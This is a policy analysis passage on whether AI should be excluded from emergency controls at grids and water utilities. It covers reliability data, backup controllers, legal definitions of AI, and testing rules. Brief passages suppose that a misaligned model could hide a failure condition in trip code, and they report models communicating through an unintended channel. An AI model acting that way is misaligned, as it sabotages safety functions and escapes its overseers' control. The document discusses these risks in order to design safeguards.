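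A simple simulator can teach operators how a process behaves, but those who need fast, accurate reactions have to train on a realistic and more expensive one. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Simulators would be most useful for practising rare emergencies, and drills with the AI switched off would be most useful for practising everyday operation.

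Minimum staffing alone is a weaker remedy, because a fully staffed control room may have nobody who has worked without AI. Staffing still matters once people have the skills, because losing the AI would add to everyone's work, and the students in the air traffic experiment resolved fewer missed conflicts when they were more tired or had a heavier workload than usual.

A company also can't wait for the AI to fail before it trains people. Suppose a company needs the equivalent of ten fully skilled staff, loses 10% of its unaided skill every quarter and takes a year to train replacements. By Gan and Gan's formula, it would have to start with the equivalent of almost 14.

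Rotation gives people real practice without a special exercise. *Flying the Needles* suggests moving long-haul pilots to short-haul flights more often. A utility that kept at least one plant or control desk running without AI could similarly rotate its operators through it, which would also show whether the conventional equipment still works. A small company with a single plant could instead schedule whole shifts with the AI off. Running for 72 hours without AI, as in the petrochemical proposal, would then test whether its staff could keep going.

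### Should the fallback be people or conventional controllers?

Some of this training would be unnecessary if the system fell back to conventional automation. A fixed-rule controller needs no practice, works equally well at any hour, and can respond in milliseconds. In the overheating example, it could automatically reduce a wind farm's output if the line stayed overloaded for 15 minutes, whether or not anyone had noticed the AI's mistake. On this view, utilities should pay to keep such controllers before they try to preserve the skills of operators who may never be quick enough.

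The argument is convincing for fast functions and routine control. The investigation of the Iberian blackout supports the argument, since it recommended automating the manual switching of voltage equipment. But some processes have no conventional controller that can do the whole job. At the JSR chemical plant, for example, people were the only fallback for the valves the AI controlled.

Conventional controllers can also deteriorate. If the grid changes for five years while a controller sits unused, its settings may be wrong when someone switches it on, and the engineer who knew how to adjust it may have left. Fixed rules cover only the situations their designers expected, and an AI failure could coincide with a storm or cyberattack that nobody planned for.

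Bainbridge was writing about conventional automation, so going back to it restores the problem she described, in which somebody still has to watch the controllers and handle whatever they can't. But this is a much smaller job than running a grid by hand, and operators can realistically practise it. Most AI-off drills should therefore leave the conventional controllers on. In a few, the trainer should also disable one of those controllers without warning, preferably in a simulator, to test whether anyone still knows what it did.

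## What does it cost in reliability to leave AI out of control and protection?

How much reliability is lost by leaving AI out depends mainly on the job it would have done. Machine-learned forecasts already help grid operators avoid large errors, but a rule limited to shutdown-critical paths would rarely affect those forecasts. It would affect emergency control and protection, where AI's measured gains come from simulations and conventional equipment already performs many of the same functions.

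### The case against exclusion

Conventional controls also fail fairly often. In the last quarter of 2025, protection systems in western North America misoperated 53 times, or in 4.3% of all operations, according to WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*. In a misoperation, the equipment fails to trip, trips too late or trips when it should not. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports a rate of nearly 6% for 2024 in the area of MRO, another regional reliability body.

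The grid is also becoming harder to protect. Solar farms and batteries connect through power electronics that limit the current during a fault, but many conventional relays detect faults by their large current. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich et al., 2025) describes how fixed thresholds work less well as power begins to flow in both directions. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC found the North American grid stayed reliable in 2025 but its margin for error was shrinking.

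People can't easily make up for the absence of AI. A major disturbance can set off hundreds or even thousands of alarms, and operators then have to do several linked tasks in the right order against different deadlines, according to *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021).

If AI can reduce these failures, a utility that refuses it accepts extra outages every year to avoid a disaster that may never happen. Some outages kill people, such as patients who depend on electrical equipment at home. AI could also prevent some of the largest blackouts by stopping a spreading failure early, so excluding it might make disasters more likely.

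*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), rates the consequences of doing without AI as high for fault detection, moderate for autonomous grid control and low for predictive maintenance. These ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement. The high rating rests largely on finding faults and hazards sooner, and an advisory system could do much of that. The report puts the consequences of an AI failure or attack in its highest category for autonomous control, so its ratings give less support to letting AI act alone.

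### Forecasting and optimisation

The best live evidence comes from Great Britain's control room, where a machine-learning service predicts solar generation from satellite images and weather data. NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026) reports that the service's errors were 38% and 39% lower than those of two older forecasts the operator used. The service was wrong by a gigawatt on 5% of days, compared with 23% for one of the older forecasts.

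Better forecasts let the operator keep fewer power stations in reserve. Based on tests with past data, NESO expects this to save up to £30 million a year. The AI forecasting service was available more than 99.5% of the time, so it could be unavailable for up to 44 hours a year. During those hours, operators can use another forecast and hold more reserve, which costs money but doesn't prevent anyone from opening a breaker.

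The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, also uses machine learning in live operations to forecast the charge left in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers. ERCOT listed real-time optimisation only as a potential use in its August 2025 white paper. Its existing program for finding a safe and economical way to run the grid is so slow that staff have to limit how many situations they study. A learned model could produce approximate answers faster, and conventional software could check the chosen answer before anyone used it.

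There is less evidence that AI makes better decisions than conventional optimisation does. In a simulation of a distribution grid preparing for possible equipment failures, *Preventive Energy Management for Distribution Systems Under Uncertain Events* (2024) found that a conventional method supplied slightly more demand than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning was faster and more adaptable.

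Stewart and colleagues cite a report that AI at Entergy Louisiana, a US utility, had prevented 536 outages by rerouting power, isolating problems and identifying transformers that were about to fail. They don't compare this with a similar network that used conventional automation. A utility can also replace a weak transformer early without putting AI in any control path.

### Emergency control

When one failed line overloads others, emergency controls try to stop the failures from spreading by changing generators' output or disconnecting customers.

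*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025) compared a learned controller with simple rules for setting generators' output on two simulated grids. The controller succeeded in 95.5% of runs on the smaller grid and 97.8% on the larger.

| Method | Success on the small grid | Success on the large grid |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 95.5% | 97.8% |
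| All generators at full output | 93.3% | 8.4% |
| All generators at half output | 85.6% | 97.0% |
| Random output | 52.0% | 51.7% |

The learned controller did well on both grids, while each fixed rule did well on only one. But an engineer would choose a rule to suit the grid, and the best rule came within 2.2 percentage points of the learned controller on the small grid and 0.8 on the large one. If each method ran 1,000 times, the 0.8-point gap is a difference of eight runs, which could easily be chance.

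None of these rules resembles the automatic load shedding that grids already have, which operated during the 2025 Iberian blackout but could not prevent the collapse. A learned controller might have acted earlier, but to show that excluding such controllers reduces reliability, researchers would have to compare them with well-designed conventional load shedding under the same conditions.

### Fault detection

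AI's strongest simulated results are in detecting short circuits. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, tested detectors on 9,022 simulated faults on a pair of 90-kilovolt lines. They cut the recordings into 20-millisecond windows and set every detector to give about one false alarm per 1,000 fault-free windows.

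| | Best learned detector | Conventional reference |
|---|---|---|
| Windows missed once the fault had developed | 0.007% | 38.3% |
| Typical time to first detection | 1.3 milliseconds | 10.2 milliseconds |
| Faults not detected within 40 milliseconds | None | 25.5% |
| Cases with a false alarm after the fault had cleared | 11.3% | 19.1% |

The comparison unfairly favours AI. The conventional detector used as the reference checks only for imbalance between the three phases of the current, so it cannot reliably detect a fault that affects all three equally. A real relay combines several methods, and engineers coordinate its settings with those of neighbouring relays. The data also contained no harmless disturbances that a relay has to ignore, such as those caused by switching on a transformer. The times exclude how long the breaker takes to open, which is much longer than either detector's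 response time.

Conditions that differ from the training data can reverse the result. *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, compared learned models with a plain limit on current. Each method's score was the average of the share of fault windows it caught and the share of other windows it correctly left alone, so 0.5 means no ability to tell them apart. On one simulated grid, under changed conditions, the plain limit scored 0.916, while the learned model treated almost every window as a fault and scored 0.499.

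Some other learned models in *EvEMTBench* scored about 0.99 under changed conditions. But the researchers had chosen the failing model because it did best on the validation data, and a utility might choose a model the same way.

The case for AI is stronger where conventional relays are weakest. A broken power line lying on dry ground may carry too little current to trip a relay, yet can still electrocute someone or start a fire. *Recurrence Plot and Change Quantile-based Deep Supervised and Semi-supervised Protection* (2025) describes a learned method that distinguished all 370 simulated low-current faults from ordinary switching. If that result held on real lines, excluding AI could lead to avoidable deaths. As with the pressure vessel, a utility could get much of the benefit by letting the learned detector trip the line but not stop the existing relay from tripping it.

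Oelhaf and colleagues reviewed 119 studies and concluded in 2025 that protection based on machine learning was often very accurate on simulated data, but that researchers had not validated it enough under real grid conditions.

Conventional protection has improved. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) counted 133 misoperations in its US region in 2024, down from 277 in 2016. Over the latest five years, 39% came from human mistakes such as wrong settings, and 44% came from failed relays, sensors, communications or power supplies. A learned detector would not repair a dead battery or a broken sensor. AI could help engineers find wrong settings before they install them, without being part of the relay.

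### Frequent small losses and a rare large one

AI could reduce the number of ordinary outages and still make the grid worse off if it occasionally caused a disaster. One way to compare these effects is to multiply how often each event happens by the damage it does, then add the results:

expected yearly loss = sum of (events per year × damage per event)

All figures in the following example are invented. AI prevents a quarter of a utility's local outages but causes a regional blackout with probability *p* in any year. It costs the same to run as the conventional controls it replaces, which keeps the comparison simple.

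| Event | Damage each time | Events a year without AI | Events a year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outage | $100,000 | 200 | 150 |
| Regional blackout from other causes | $2 billion | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Regional blackout caused by AI | $5 billion | 0 | *p* |

Without AI, the expected loss is $20 million from local outages and $20 million from blackouts, or $40 million a year. With AI, it is $35 million plus $5 billion × *p*. Excluding AI therefore pays if

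*p* > $5 million ÷ $5 billion = 0.001,

or more than one AI-caused blackout in 1,000 years.

A fair comparison has to include any disasters that AI prevents. If AI also reduced the rate of other regional blackouts from 0.01 to 0.008 a year, it would save another $4 million a year, and the break-even probability would rise to 0.0018, or about once in 560 years.

The failure rate above which excluding AI saves money varies widely between uses. An AI solar forecast might save $30 million a year, and its worst failure might do only $100 million of damage because operators hold reserves. Excluding it would save money only if that failure happened more than three times a decade. AI that opens breakers in an emergency shutdown might save $50,000 a year, since people rarely use the function and a conventional controller can already perform it. If a failure cost $500 million, excluding it would save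 money at any rate above once in 10,000 years. This is the best argument for a narrow rule, which would give up little of what AI saves and protect the functions where failure would do the most damage.

AI may also be worthwhile for a utility but not for society as a whole. In the first example, if the utility bore only $500 million of the damage and customers and other companies bore the other $4.5 billion, the utility would break even at one blackout in 100 years, ten times the frequency at which society would.

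### Why nobody knows the probability

At the break-even point in the first example, AI would look better than conventional control in 999 years out of 1,000. A good record for AI over five or ten years is therefore very weak evidence about whether excluding it is worthwhile.

Being 95% confident that an event happens less than once in 1,000 years takes about 3,000 years of operation without one, by the same arithmetic as for safety integrity levels. A hundred utilities could accumulate 1,000 years of operation in a decade, but only if their systems failed independently and nobody changed the models. If they all ran the same model, that decade would provide only about ten years of evidence about a fault that affects them all at once.

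Past failures are also a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker can choose the worst moment. The rare event might instead be a government order to switch the AI off, for which reliability records contain no failure rate. The damage would then come from having no other way to run the grid.

Correlated failure makes the damage larger as well as harder to predict. Suppose AI runs 100 substations, each with a 1% chance of a serious error in a given year, and an isolated error costs $1 million. The expected loss is $1 million a year. Now suppose one faulty update causes all the errors, so every substation fails together once in 100 years. Each substation is as reliable as before, but the grid may collapse, and repair crews cannot reach every site at once. If the damage is $5 billion instead of the $100 million that 100 isolated errors would cost, the expected loss rises to $50 million a year.

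Suppliers already serve enough devices for this to happen. According to Stewart and colleagues, the metering company Itron is adding hardware for running AI models to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices. They also list synchronised responses that destabilise voltage or frequency among the operational risks of AI. A utility that tests one device thoroughly learns little about how millions of them would behave together.

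### AI inside fixed limits

Run-time assurance is a middle course between excluding AI and relying on it, similar to the supervised arrangement that Myklebust and colleagues present for safety functions. A simple controller takes over from the AI before conditions become dangerous. Engineers must prove that this controller can keep the equipment safe starting from any condition the AI might leave it in, but they don't need to prove that the AI is reliable.

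Suppose AI decides how much current a transformer carries, and the transformer must stay below 110°C. Again, the figures are invented.

1. **Build the backup.** Engineers design a conventional controller that cuts the load to a fixed, safe level. They verify that this takes no more than three minutes to stop the temperature from rising.
2. **Find the worst case.** Whatever the AI does, the transformer can heat up by no more than 2°C a minute. A monitor checks the temperature once a minute, and its sensor may be wrong by 1°C.
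3. **Set the boundary.** The temperature could rise for one minute before the next check and for three more while the backup acts. The AI therefore has to lose control at 110 − 2 × (1 + 3) − 1 = 101°C.
4. **Switch.** At 101°C, the monitor disconnects the AI's commands and the backup takes over. It does the same if the AI stops responding.
5. **Prevent rapid switching.** The AI stays out until the transformer has cooled well below the boundary and a person has readmitted it.

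An AI-free path requires a monitor, a switch and a backup that contain no machine learning. Stewart and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which control returns to operators or fixed rules if the AI's output leaves its expected range or its reported confidence is low. Reported confidence is the weaker trigger because it can be high even when the model is wrong.

To keep the transformer safe, the boundary prevents the AI from running it at 105°C, which might have been profitable. A slower backup would need an even wider safety margin.

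The guarantee also holds only if its assumptions do. If a cooling fan has failed and the transformer heats up by 4°C a minute, it could reach 118°C before the backup stops the rise. A sensor stuck at 90°C would prevent the switch to the backup. Below the boundary, the AI can still make poor decisions that waste energy or wear out equipment.

Limits at each site don't protect the whole grid either. If 100 batteries may each change their output by 20 megawatts, a shared error could move 2,000 megawatts at once without any battery breaking its own limit. Switching all of them to their backups at once could disturb the grid again, so an order to turn off the AI should have them switch in stages if time allows.

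The method suits gradual control better than fault detection. A transformer gives several minutes' warning, and its temperature is easy to measure. A monitor supervising a learned fault detector would have to determine whether there was a fault, which is the detector's job. Either decision, to trip or not, can also be dangerous, because an unnecessary trip may cut power to a hospital and a missed one may start a fire. It is simpler to use a conventional relay that can always trip by itself.

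### Paying for a path that nobody uses

The backup needs its own controller, sensor and power supply, and engineers have to update its settings whenever the grid changes. Operators also need to practise using the backup. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that people must stay able to perform some high-impact tasks that they may never have to do in their careers.

In the blackout example, suppose a backup costs $2 million a year and prevents nine in ten of the blackouts that AI would otherwise cause. It pays for itself if

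*p* > $2 million ÷ (0.9 × $5 billion) = 0.00044.

The combination of AI and backup still saves $3 million a year before any AI-caused blackouts, and one in ten of those gets through. It is therefore better than excluding AI as long as

*p* < $3 million ÷ (0.1 × $5 billion) = 0.006.

| Chance of AI causing a blackout in a year, before any backup | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 2,250 | AI without a backup |
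| Between 1 in 2,250 and 1 in 167 | AI with a backup |
| More than 1 in 167 | No AI |

This wide middle range is useful when nobody knows the probability, but it depends on maintaining the backup. If the backup worked only half the time, the range would shrink to between 1 in 1,250 and 1 in 833, and the backup would rarely be the best choice.

A backup can deteriorate that far between tests. One that develops a fault once every ten years on average is broken about 5% of the time if it is tested every year, and about 21% of the time if it is tested every five years.

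Testing carries risks too. ReliabilityFirst describes mistakes staff leave behind after working on equipment, such as open test switches or settings loaded into the wrong relay. In 2024, one such mistake kept the protection from disconnecting a generator during a fault on the high-voltage grid.

Using the backup regularly may be better than testing it occasionally. If the utility ran on conventional controls one day a month, it would lose about $160,000 of the $5 million the AI saves each year, but it would find hidden faults within weeks.

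## Could a rule against AI in emergency controls be enforced as automation deepens?

Regulators could probably enforce a rule that required operators to perform a few named functions with the AI off while an inspector watched. A general ban on AI components would be much harder to enforce, because it would need a definition of AI that fits control equipment, and inspectors would have to find learned models that suppliers may not have disclosed. Either rule would also face pressure for exemptions. Legislators in California and Montana weakened their proposals before any utility had to comply.

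### Defining AI in law

The table applies three legal definitions that are in force to four pieces of equipment. A state estimator is software that calculates the grid's most likely condition from incomplete and noisy measurements. Control rooms have used state estimators for decades.

| Equipment | California | European Union | Montana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pressure limit that trips a heater | Probably not AI | Not AI | Not AI |
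| State estimator | Arguably AI | Unclear | Not AI |
| Small neural network that trips a breaker | AI | AI | AI, but regulated only if it makes or strongly influences a "consequential decision" |
| Learned security monitor that can block a command | AI | AI | AI, but exempt as cybersecurity |

California's law on large AI developers defines AI as machine-based systems that can "infer" from their input how to generate outputs that influence their surroundings. The EU AI Act uses similar wording, but its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Montana's definition covers only systems based on machine learning.

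SB 1011, a 2026 California bill on AI at electricity and gas utilities, used the state's existing definition of AI. In the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce objects that this definition could cover outage-management software, power-plant controls and decades of other standard utility technology. The objection is overstated for a fixed limit, which infers nothing in any ordinary sense, but reasonable for a state estimator. Such broad coverage would create extra paperwork under a disclosure rule, but under a ban utilities could lose working equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC count some safety instrumented systems as AI that does not learn, so a ban that borrowed their definition could outlaw the conventional shutdown systems it was meant to protect.

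Montana's narrower law could instead miss AI that helps operate emergency controls. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) exempts AI intended for "a narrow procedural task", which is how a supplier might describe a model that passes an operator's command to a breaker. It also exempts technology that makes recommendations in natural language under an acceptable use policy, so a chatbot that tells operators which breaker to open could also be exempt. The section does not define "consequential decision". Colorado's 2024 AI law used the phrase for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and if it means the same in Montana's law, a model that opened breakers would not be covered.

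Suppliers could also avoid the rule by changing the product itself. Suppose a neural network reads two sensors, each with 100 possible values. An engineer can run it once for every combination and store the 10,000 answers in a table. A controller that uses the table contains no network but behaves identically. A definition could cover the table by including any controller whose values came from training data, but it might then also cover ordinary controllers, because engineers have long fitted their constants to test data.

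For a few emergency functions, a regulator could avoid much of the difficulty of enforcement by listing what the control path may contain. The list might include mechanical devices, relays, and programs whose logic a reviewer can read in full and whose settings a named engineer can justify. A table of 10,000 values would not qualify, because nobody could justify each one. The list would also exclude useful conventional software such as state estimators, so it would suit a pump's emergency controls better than a whole control room.

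### Finding AI inside a vendor's product

An inventory includes only the AI that the people compiling it know about. Ampyx Cyber describes how a vendor can turn on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier, or an employee can connect an approved tool to a new source of data. It recommends recording where each AI tool runs, what it connects to, who uses it and how its output affects the work. This record would help an emergency planner, but the next unnoticed update would make it out of date.

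CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to ask vendors for a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product, and for details of where any AI models are hosted. If the list includes a library for running neural networks, the product can probably run one. A product without such a library could still contain a neural network, because a supplier can convert a small one into ordinary arithmetic inside the controller's own program.

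The hardware gives an inspector some firmer evidence. A language model with 7 billion learned values needs about 3.5 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte per value, so a protective relay with a few megabytes cannot hold it. A small network with ten inputs, 32 intermediate units and one output has

(10 × 32) + 32 + 32 + 1 = 385 learned values,

which fit in 1,540 bytes at four bytes each. Almost any digital controller has room for that. An inspector could therefore rule out a language model inside a relay quite cheaply, but not a small classifier.

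A regulator could look for small AI models by requiring signed declarations from suppliers, comparing the installed software's digital fingerprint with that of the declared version, and sending a few devices each year to a laboratory to have their software reverse-engineered. Random checks would deter false declarations only if someone could punish the suppliers who made them. Since US infrastructure rules typically bind operators and not suppliers, the penalty might have to come through purchase contracts or product certification.

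### Dependence outside the site

A pump with no AI in its controls may still need a telephone network, fuel deliveries and repair crews scheduled by AI. A water company could not inspect all of its suppliers and their suppliers, but it can work out how long the pump would run without each of them.

In an invented example, a pumping station's diesel generator burns 50 litres an hour and has a 2,400-litre tank, so it can run for 48 hours. If the station has to run for 72 hours, it needs

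72 × 50 = 3,600 litres.

With another 1,200 litres of fuel on site, the company no longer needs to know how its supplier schedules tankers. Similarly, a printed rota and a stock of spare parts mean it doesn't need to know how the crew scheduling and warehouse software works. The company can't stockpile phone service, so it would need its own radios or a direct line to the people who give the orders.

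This approach works for days but not for months. A country that switched off all its AI for a year would also have to restore the suppliers, and a rule about pump controls could not do that.

### When AI writes the code but does not run in it

Suppose an AI system writes the program that shuts down a heater when the pressure reaches 14 bar, engineers install it, and no learned component runs in the controller afterwards. There are good reasons for and against calling this shutdown path AI-free.

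An emergency control program written by AI could arguably still count as AI-free, because it would keep working if every AI system went offline. Engineers can read it, test it and keep a copy, just as they can with a program written by a person. A rule about who wrote the code would also be nearly impossible to enforce, since no one can reliably tell from a finished program whether a person or an AI wrote it.

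The objection is that the path may still depend on AI in ways that matter in an emergency. If the same model wrote the control program and the trip program, one misunderstanding could make both fail. A compromised or misaligned model could hide a condition under which the trip fails. And if staff have relied on AI for all their programming, they may be unable to correct a fault while the AI is off.

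The better answer depends on how long the AI stays off. For an emergency stop or a three-day run, nobody should need to rewrite the program, so a spare controller with a tested copy would be enough. Over several months, equipment and operating conditions change, so the company would need engineers who could alter the code without AI. A regulator could accept the path as AI-free in operation but require the company to disclose how it wrote the code and provide stronger evidence that the code is correct.

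Machine-checked proofs could supply some of that evidence. Such a proof sets out, step by step, why a program must have a stated property, and a separate program checks each step. The engineer has to trust the checker and the statement of the property, but not the AI that wrote the proof. In the nuclear upgrades of the 1990s, however, engineers found the control software too large for such methods.

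AI has greatly reduced the labour of formal verification. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which the AI model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

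Memory safety would be useful in a shutdown controller but far from sufficient, since a program with no memory errors might still never trip the heater. The engineers would need to prove, roughly, that whenever the pressure reading stays at or above 14 bar for 0.2 seconds, the program switches off the output that holds the heating valve open, and that only a person's reset can switch it on again. A proof for every possible input would also rule out a hidden condition that blocks the trip, whoever wrote the code.

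The proof would still hold if the sensor were stuck at 10 bar or if 14 bar were the wrong limit, so people who understand the vessel have to write the property and check the equipment around the program. A trip program is short, though, so this is a promising use of the method. An inspector could also rerun the checker after each update without understanding how the AI found the proof.

### Three ways to write the rule

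A regulator could ban AI from the emergency control path, require the path to be independent of AI, or require the operator to show that the path works without AI.

| | Ban the technology | Require independence | Require a demonstrated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an inspector checks | Component lists, software fingerprints and sample devices | Wiring, power supplies, networks, suppliers and programming tools | Whether the equipment does its job with all known AI disconnected |
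| How an operator could game it | Relabel the model, or move it just outside the listed path | Buy two brands that use the same underlying model | Choose an easy day, bring in extra staff, or leave an undeclared model running |
| Main cost | Useful equipment lost, and constant disputes over definitions | A second controller, sensor and power supply at each site | Staff time, lost efficiency and the risk of a disturbance during the test |

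Requiring independence has worked for nuclear regulators, who can examine a design before anyone builds it. At an old waterworks with equipment from 20 suppliers, proving independence on paper could cost more than testing it. An operator may also satisfy the rule with a backup that contains its own AI, unless the regulator also bans AI in the backup.

A demonstrated result is the best main requirement for existing sites, because it can reveal a dead battery, a forgotten password or an untrained crew as well as a dependence on AI. It still requires a definition of AI, since someone has to decide what to switch off. But a mistake in the definition does less damage than it would under a ban, because a company whose conventional program is wrongly included loses the use of it for three days rather than permanently.

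Disconnection should be physical wherever possible. Ampyx Cyber reports that in OpenAI's July 2026 security tests, the models communicated with each other through an internal software-distribution tool that nobody had intended as a channel. An inspector who saw only a setting marked "AI off" could miss such a connection, but an unplugged cable leaves much less doubt.

### A requirement an inspector could check

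A rule for a water company's main pumps might read:

> Every 12 months, the company must start its main pumps and supply its normal service area for 72 hours with every declared machine-learned component in the pumps' control path and every outside data link disconnected. The regulator chooses a starting time within a 60-day window and gives 24 hours' notice. Only staff already on the rota may operate the pumps, using the company's own radios. An inspector attends the start and the finish and makes one unannounced visit. The company passes if pressure stays within its legal limits and staff stop and restart one pump by hand. If safety requires it, staff must end the run early, and the company must correct the fault and repeat the run within 90 days. After any change to the control software, the company must complete a four-hour run before relying on the new version.

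The short notice and the ordinary rota make the test harder for the company to stage. Letting staff end the run protects customers, and the company should not pay a fine when they do, because staff might otherwise keep a failing test going.

The rule would still miss some weaknesses, because a 72-hour run may not include a controller's weekly licence check, and an undeclared model inside a pump's motor controller would keep running. The regulator would therefore need suppliers' declarations about licences and learned components, with laboratory checks on a sample of devices.

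Inspection itself need not be expensive. Suppose a regulator oversees 200 companies and each of the three visits takes one and a half working days, including travel:

200 × 3 × 1.5 = 900 inspector-days a year.

At 215 working days each, that is just over four inspectors. At $200,000 a year each, they would cost about $840,000 a year. All these figures are invented. For comparison, California officials expected SB 1011 to cost the state's utility regulator in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, mostly for writing standards and reviewing plans.

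The operators' costs are harder to estimate. In 2025 the Assembly Appropriations Committee warned that SB 833, the earlier California bill that would have required human approval of AI actions, might cost state agencies tens of millions of dollars a year in total. The emergency services office alone expected to spend $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year afterwards. Continuous human approval needs staff all year, while a yearly run needs them for three days. However, a company that failed the run would also have to repair or replace equipment.

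### What a testing duty achieves in practice

Electric utilities already have a comparable duty under NERC's standard PRC-005, which requires them to maintain and test protective relays and the batteries and circuits that trip breakers. In the early years of mandatory enforcement, it was among the most frequently violated standards. Many of the violations were for missed tests or missing records, which didn't necessarily mean that a relay would have failed.

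At first, each utility chose its own testing intervals and had to justify them. NERC later set maximum intervals, such as six years for a relay that doesn't monitor itself and four months for a basic check of a substation battery. An auditor can check a date much more easily than an engineering argument, which is a reason to set a maximum interval in any AI-off rule instead of asking for "regular" tests.

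PRC-005 audits rely heavily on records, which show only that someone reported doing a test. Some of Spain's black-start plants did not work in 2025 despite a legal duty. Inspectors could attend a yearly test run for a short list of functions, though not every relay test on the grid.

### How a mandate weakens

California's bills became more flexible at each stage. According to CalMatters, an earlier draft of SB 833 exempted existing automated systems if human oversight would cause an immediate pause that destabilised them. The later version made an exception where approval would be "substantially disruptive", and this covered both new and existing systems.

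SB 1011, the same senator's second attempt, was aimed at utilities. As introduced in February 2026, it would have required them to let qualified staff override automated decisions, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026). By April, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1011*, it would also have required utilities to show that they employed enough people to keep human review from becoming "nominal". That was a sensible way to address the problem of overworked operators approving everything.

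In May, a committee removed that workforce requirement and the detailed criteria for human approval. It left the regulator to decide what staffing and approval were sufficient, partly to reduce state costs (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, *SB 1011*, 2026). The bill would still have let the regulator prohibit a harmful AI model. Two weeks later, Senator McNerney had the bill moved to the inactive file (LegiScan, *CA SB1011*, 2026). The two-year legislative session has since ended.

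The resistance was specific to infrastructure. On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed another of McNerney's bills, which bars AI from firing or disciplining workers without human oversight, according to the California State Senate's *2026 Legislative and Budget Packages* (2026). Unions had supported both bills, but gas and electricity companies, municipal utilities and the Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1011.

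Montana's legislature weakened even the bill's statement of purpose. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure and return it to human control as a public interest strong enough to justify restricting computing. The amended text replaced that ability with the development of a risk management policy. Because the list is not exhaustive, a future Montana agency could still argue that shutdown is such an interest, but it would no longer have the clearest support for that argument.

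Once enacted, a rule can become harder to enforce as old equipment is replaced. Suppose a utility has ten spares for a discontinued conventional controller and uses two a year. It has five years to find a substitute, and by then most products on sale may include AI. The utility will probably ask for an exemption, and the regulator will find it hard to refuse if the alternative is an unsafe plant. A rule based on results is easier to maintain, because the utility can buy any new controller that meets the requirement with its AI features disconnected. If enough utilities are bound by the rule, suppliers also have a reason to keep making controllers that comply.

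A regulated monopoly can ask to recover the cost of a backup from its customers. The owner of a power plant in a competitive market cannot raise its price alone, and will want to drop the backup if rivals don't have one. Grid operators already solve a similar problem by paying some plants for black-start service. They could pay for AI-free operation in the same way and withhold payment after a failed test.

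Regulators' expertise is another weak point. Opponents of SB 1011 argued that California's utility regulator was not equipped to regulate AI models, and the Senate's analysts were unsure whether it knew which models all the utilities used. Montana's code directs companies to a standard called "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a slip for ISO/IEC 42001. These are good reasons to prefer a test of the pumps to a review of the AI, since a water inspector can judge whether the pressure held for three days without knowing how a neural network works.

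### Proposals before governments

The main US proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, applies to AI companies rather than infrastructure operators. It would let homeland security officials order a developer to shut down its model in a "loss-of-control scenario". *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill defines this as a model taking a risky action its developer did not intend. A utility asked to help carry out such an order would have no new duty to keep AI out of its breakers or pumps.

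Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, similarly criticise current US proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to a runaway AI system quickly. If the company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. They would therefore need clear legal authority to disconnect a system as well as a tested way to do it.

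Britain has proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, for its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check how developers manage the risks, and AI serves the public good. The first aim could support a rule on emergency controls, but the announcement covers AI systems in general and sets no requirement for power or water companies. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

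Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is a more practical place for such a rule. It would tighten duties on essential services such as energy and water and extend them to data centres and managed IT providers. One law would then cover both the data centres that someone might need to switch off and many of the companies that would have to keep working afterwards. As the government describes it, the bill would require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but not to show that they can operate without AI.
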